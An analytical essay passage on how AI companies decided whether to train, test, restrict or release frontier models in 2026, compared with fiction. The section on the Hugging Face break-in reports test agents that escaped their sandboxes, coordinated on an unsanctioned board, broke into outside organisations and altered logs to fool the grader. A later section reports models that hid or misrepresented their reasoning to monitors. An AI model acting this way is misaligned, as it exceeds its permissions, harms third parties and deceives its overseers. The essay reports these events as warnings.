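Musk later sued OpenAI, and at the trial in 2026 people on the losing side of the dispute described their reasons under oath. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that there was "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). She described a pattern of behaviour that included a lack of candour and resistance to board oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of consistent lying and of pitting executives against one another. He wrote the 52-page memo at the board's request and had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year,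 according to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station's news site. A sudden discovery therefore can't explain his complaint, though it might have affected the timing.

In March 2024 OpenAI had published a summary of an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which also blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. The summary was weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI had commissioned the inquiry and would have welcomed that finding, but the testimony of Altman's opponents makes it more convincing.

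Trust still affects safety, since a board cannot judge a release it doesn't know about. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a 2024 podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In *WarGames*, by contrast, General Beringer knows about the plan to install the computer and argues against it, though he loses.

ChatGPT could not have caused catastrophic harm in 2022, so this case is mostly evidence about overseers. OpenAI's directors had more power than Forbin had in *Colossus*, because they could legally dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. But they couldn't make the dismissal last once the staff were ready to leave. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. The directors had also discussed merging with Anthropic and putting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge, according to *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk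 v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Chelsea_Sun, 2025).

### Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The general-purpose model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the company held it back because the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

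Anthropic gave access to the members of a consortium called Project Glasswing. They include Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to the software vendor WaveSpeed. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks. According to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never published such a document for a model it was not selling.

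The value of this head start depends on how fast the partners work. Suppose they know of a thousand serious flaws and fix a tenth of the remaining ones each week. About 350 are left after ten weeks and 120 after twenty. If a rival starts selling an equally capable model to everyone in week ten, criminals can exploit about 350 flaws instead of a thousand. A temporary restriction can therefore do lasting good, although it helps least with software whose makers are not partners.

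Safety may not have been Anthropic's only motive for restricting the model. The company also said the model was very expensive to run and that it wanted to make the model more efficient before any general release. The restriction gave large companies a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. By June the government was involved in deciding who could use the strongest models, and Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives wanted rules instead of case-by-case choices.

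The Preview never went on general sale, but similar models did. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.1 from 1 September. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes Fable as the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1 but with different safeguards. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Fable refuses risky requests about hacking and biology or passes them to other Claude models. These versions also addressed customers' complaints, including that the earlier release refused too much, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such complaints could also lead a company to loosen safeguards that were working.

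OpenAI made a similar decision about a model called Astra. In August it slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached "Critical", a danger level in OpenAI's own safety rules. On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

The founders in *Silicon Valley* face almost the same problem when their network learns to break encryption. They think about releasing it or wrecking it, but never about letting the banks and hospitals at risk use it first to repair their defences.

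### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. It ran many copies as *agents*, which act without step-by-step instructions, and meant to keep each one in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. But the sandboxes shared a software repository, which the agents used to communicate, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and then altered records of their activity to fool the automated grader.

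METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The American Conservative attributes the attack to a search for answers to the test, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could be catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This was a competitor's judgement, and no experiment supports that timeline, but he added that every leading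 company should act as though the break-in had happened to it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A configuration error had given the models internet access. Meta disclosed a similar intrusion in August. In September Google admitted, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

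If each of Anthropic's three intrusions came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company that inspected a thousand runs would have a 2 per cent chance of seeing an intrusion. A clean trial of ordinary size is therefore very weak evidence of how a system will behave over millions of runs, and relying on one would be a milder version of the mistake Congress makes in *Terminator 2*. The rate would be much higher in tests that share the same configuration error.

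Like Sable's overnight run in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, OpenAI's test was a deployment decided on inside the company, and its main safeguard was isolation, which failed. Dyer's team in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* expects a hostile system and tests it on a space station, whereas ExploitGym used ordinary computers that were less isolated than the people responsible for it thought.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. By Dennis Thompson's standard, executives are responsible if they should have known that a failure of this kind was likely, even if they couldn't have predicted that it would involve a message board. Any company that has a similar failure after July 2026 will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known.

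### A resignation and many anonymous doubts

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because Anthropic was known for its work on safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he found the company's efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

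Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (making models behave as their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

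Coxon's exit also worked as what Albert Hirschman called "voice", or speaking up to change an organization, since it drew agreement from a senior colleague who was staying. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace. He gave the Hugging Face break-in and the growing use of AI to build AI as his reasons, so the essay may have had nothing to do with the resignation.

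On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported much wider doubts in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models had been hard or impossible to control in tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed over whether to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

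Two dozen sources are a lot for one news story, and what Hubinger wrote under his own name makes the report easier to believe. But the sources don't show what percentage of the staff has doubts, since some were outside the companies and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. An anonymous survey of all employees would show how common the doubts are.

OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins during training.

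### Rivals and speed

Of the pressures in these cases, race pressure has the strongest evidence. In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement describing intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. According to Fortune's (2026) report on the resignation, one of Coxon's colleagues said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. These people are describing their own workplaces, and some risk their careers by doing so.

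Competitors sometimes step in. After Anthropic refused two military uses of its models, OpenAI announced within hours that it had agreed to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026).

But race pressure didn't decide every case. OpenAI slowed Astra in August, and a few days later Anthropic said that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. A novel in which a company under such pressure could not wait would not match either of that year's delays.

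The companies also put themselves under pressure to move fast. Amodei says that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. The committee in *AI 2027* faces a more extreme version of this pressure. In November Anthropic adopted a 14-day ban on using a newly trained frontier model to make future models more capable. The ban exempts safety work, and the company decides what qualifies. I expect most arguments about the rule to be over what counts as safety work.

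### Investors and the share price

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press).

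The best document on investors is Anthropic's prospectus, because investors can sue a company over false statements in its prospectus. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The prospectus had also disclosed the delay in October, as a business risk. The blogger points out that nobody outside the company can check when training was due to start or when it will start, but accepts that the legal risk makes a wholly invented delay unlikely.

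Share prices are poor evidence of how investors reacted to the report or the delay. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price on the morning of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. They rose about 7 per cent on the morning when news of the delay spread. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay. AI shares in general had also been falling, which may explain the earlier drop.

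Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. No published minutes or messages from these cases show an executive making that choice. Any evidence would most likely be in internal documents, and the Musk trial suggests that outsiders usually see those only when somebody sues.

Critics also suspect the opposite motive, that companies talk about danger to advertise their products as powerful and to encourage rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Both suspicions could be correct, since a company might sincerely fear its product and also profit from saying so.

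### The claim that a safer company must stay in front

Anthropic has a reason to compete that hardly any character in the company stories gives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety methods and want to match its practices because these attract good employees. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice.

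Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI soon made the same promise, which supports the view that one company can influence its rivals. Amodei accepts that a company has more influence when it leads, but also that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its caution, and that it could set an example while in second place.

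Coxon gave a less flattering account in the thread announcing his resignation, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but think they have to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. David Luban accepted this defence, that someone worse would do it, only from officials who keep reducing the harm and have allies. Anthropic's worried employees plainly have allies, but whether their company reduces the total danger depends on how its rivals would behave without it, which nobody can observe.

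The claim also depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead over China. Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, would pause research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If he is right about the time needed, a lead of a few months cannot achieve what Amodei wants from it.

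### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when the other three companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's first essay. They say a slower pace gives subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to any company slowing down by itself.

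A simple example shows why slowing down alone is much harder. Two companies compete for a market worth 100. They split it equally if both slow down or both race. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A disaster would leave both with nothing. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if both slow down, 20 per cent if only one races, and 30 per cent if both race. The table gives what one company can expect on average.

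| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows down** | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |
| **It races** | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 0.7 × 50 = 35 |

The company gains 19 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does, but each company would get 45 if both slowed down and only 35 if both raced. By slowing down, the company cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, whether or not its rival does the same. It would therefore slow down alone only if it counted a disaster as a loss of more than 190, nearly twice the value of the market. Liability for damage can raise the loss a company expects, but no court could collect compensation for a catastrophe that killed most people.

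An agreement that nobody could check would not solve this, since each company would still gain by breaking it in secret. Outside evaluators are meant partly to provide that check. According to thezvi, however, the companies have so far given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

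Amodei had seen the legal problem before the lawsuit and asked the government for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). The plaintiffs are right that rivals who agree to hold back a product may be doing it for money, and *The American Conservative* calls the idea a cartel. Most antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Whatever a court decides, the lawsuit shows that the legal risk is enough to discourage cautious company lawyers.

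In his second essay, Amodei asks for a law that binds every company, which would make a private agreement unnecessary. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The companies later signed a commitment with him to police themselves. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. The characters in the company stories quarrel over whether to stop, but none of them considers that stopping together might be illegal.

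### The companies' case for releasing

Companies have reasons to release powerful models besides profit and competition. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within a decade. If he is even partly right, delaying release would also lead to deaths. Defenders of computer networks need strong models because attackers will eventually have them. Once a model is released, outside users and researchers may also find faults that the company's staff missed.

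Anthropic is right that keeping a model inside a company stops strangers from misusing it, but this does much less to limit what the model does by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had never been on sale. Anthropic's August risk report describes an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for programming and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An error or hidden flaw in that work could reach later products even if Model 2 is never released.

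But this argument does not show that releasing a model is safe. A company that cannot control a model in its own tests has no reason to expect better control with millions of users. The argument instead supports checking models earlier, before training and before employees rely on them. Amodei's proposed law would do that. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* that the law would let regulators block internal use as well as sales.

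Internal use also has political drawbacks. If only a few companies have the strongest models, outsiders have to trust those companies' accounts of what the models can do, and the companies gain an advantage over everyone else in science, business and security. Mills describes the option of limited access through products for scientists and businesses, which would spread some of the benefit but leave the companies in charge.

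### One switch, one villain, one moment

The films about governments lead audiences to expect a single day when somebody switches the machine on. A company today makes a series of smaller decisions about whether to train a model, let it act in tests, use it for its own work, give partners access to it and sell it with safeguards. Harm can begin at any of these stages. In 2026, companies also temporarily decided against going ahead at nearly all of them.

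| Model | What the company held back | How long it waited | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General sale | February to June, before similar models reached the public | Partners used it to find software flaws |
| Astra | Its release, then its strongest hacking abilities | From August, with a broad release planned soon after 1 September | Trusted testers had fuller access |
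| Model 2 | All outside use | No plans to release it in August | Anthropic's staff used it heavily |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its rollout, after researchers raised concerns | From 28 September; a successor was available by November | OpenAI kept developing new models |
| Anthropic's next model | The main stage of training | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller experiments |

Fiction has few decisions like these, because a delayed or limited release makes a weak ending to a scene. In most stories, the system is either released or destroyed. A viewer who learned about these choices from films might dismiss a four-month delay as meaningless, or take it as proof that the danger is over.

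The record also lacks the fiction's villain. Sutskever's memo accuses one man, much as the film *Artificial* does, but Sutskever then helped to bring him back. In the Hugging Face case, there is no sign that the people who designed the test, connected the sandboxes or decided how closely to watch the agents wanted the result. Amodei, Altman and their critics inside the companies largely agree that the danger is serious, but they disagree about what one company can do about it. A story in which a greedy executive ignores a wise scientist would miss that disagreement.

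These stories also have hardly any characters who publish hundreds of pages of risk reports on a product while continuing to build it. thezvi finds such reports valuable because they often reveal things that embarrass the companies, but thinks a company could easily satisfy the reporting requirement without revealing much if it wanted to. The company also chooses the tests and writes the conclusions. Even so, outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic described it, whereas the CIA in *Colossus* has to guess at Guardian from scattered signs.

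These refusals are easier to reverse than the decisions in *Colossus*, for better and worse. A company can end a restriction whenever it likes. It can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a stolen copy, which is why Anthropic is spending part of its delay on security. For now, Anthropic judges whether its own security is good enough, and Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if its security falls short by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).
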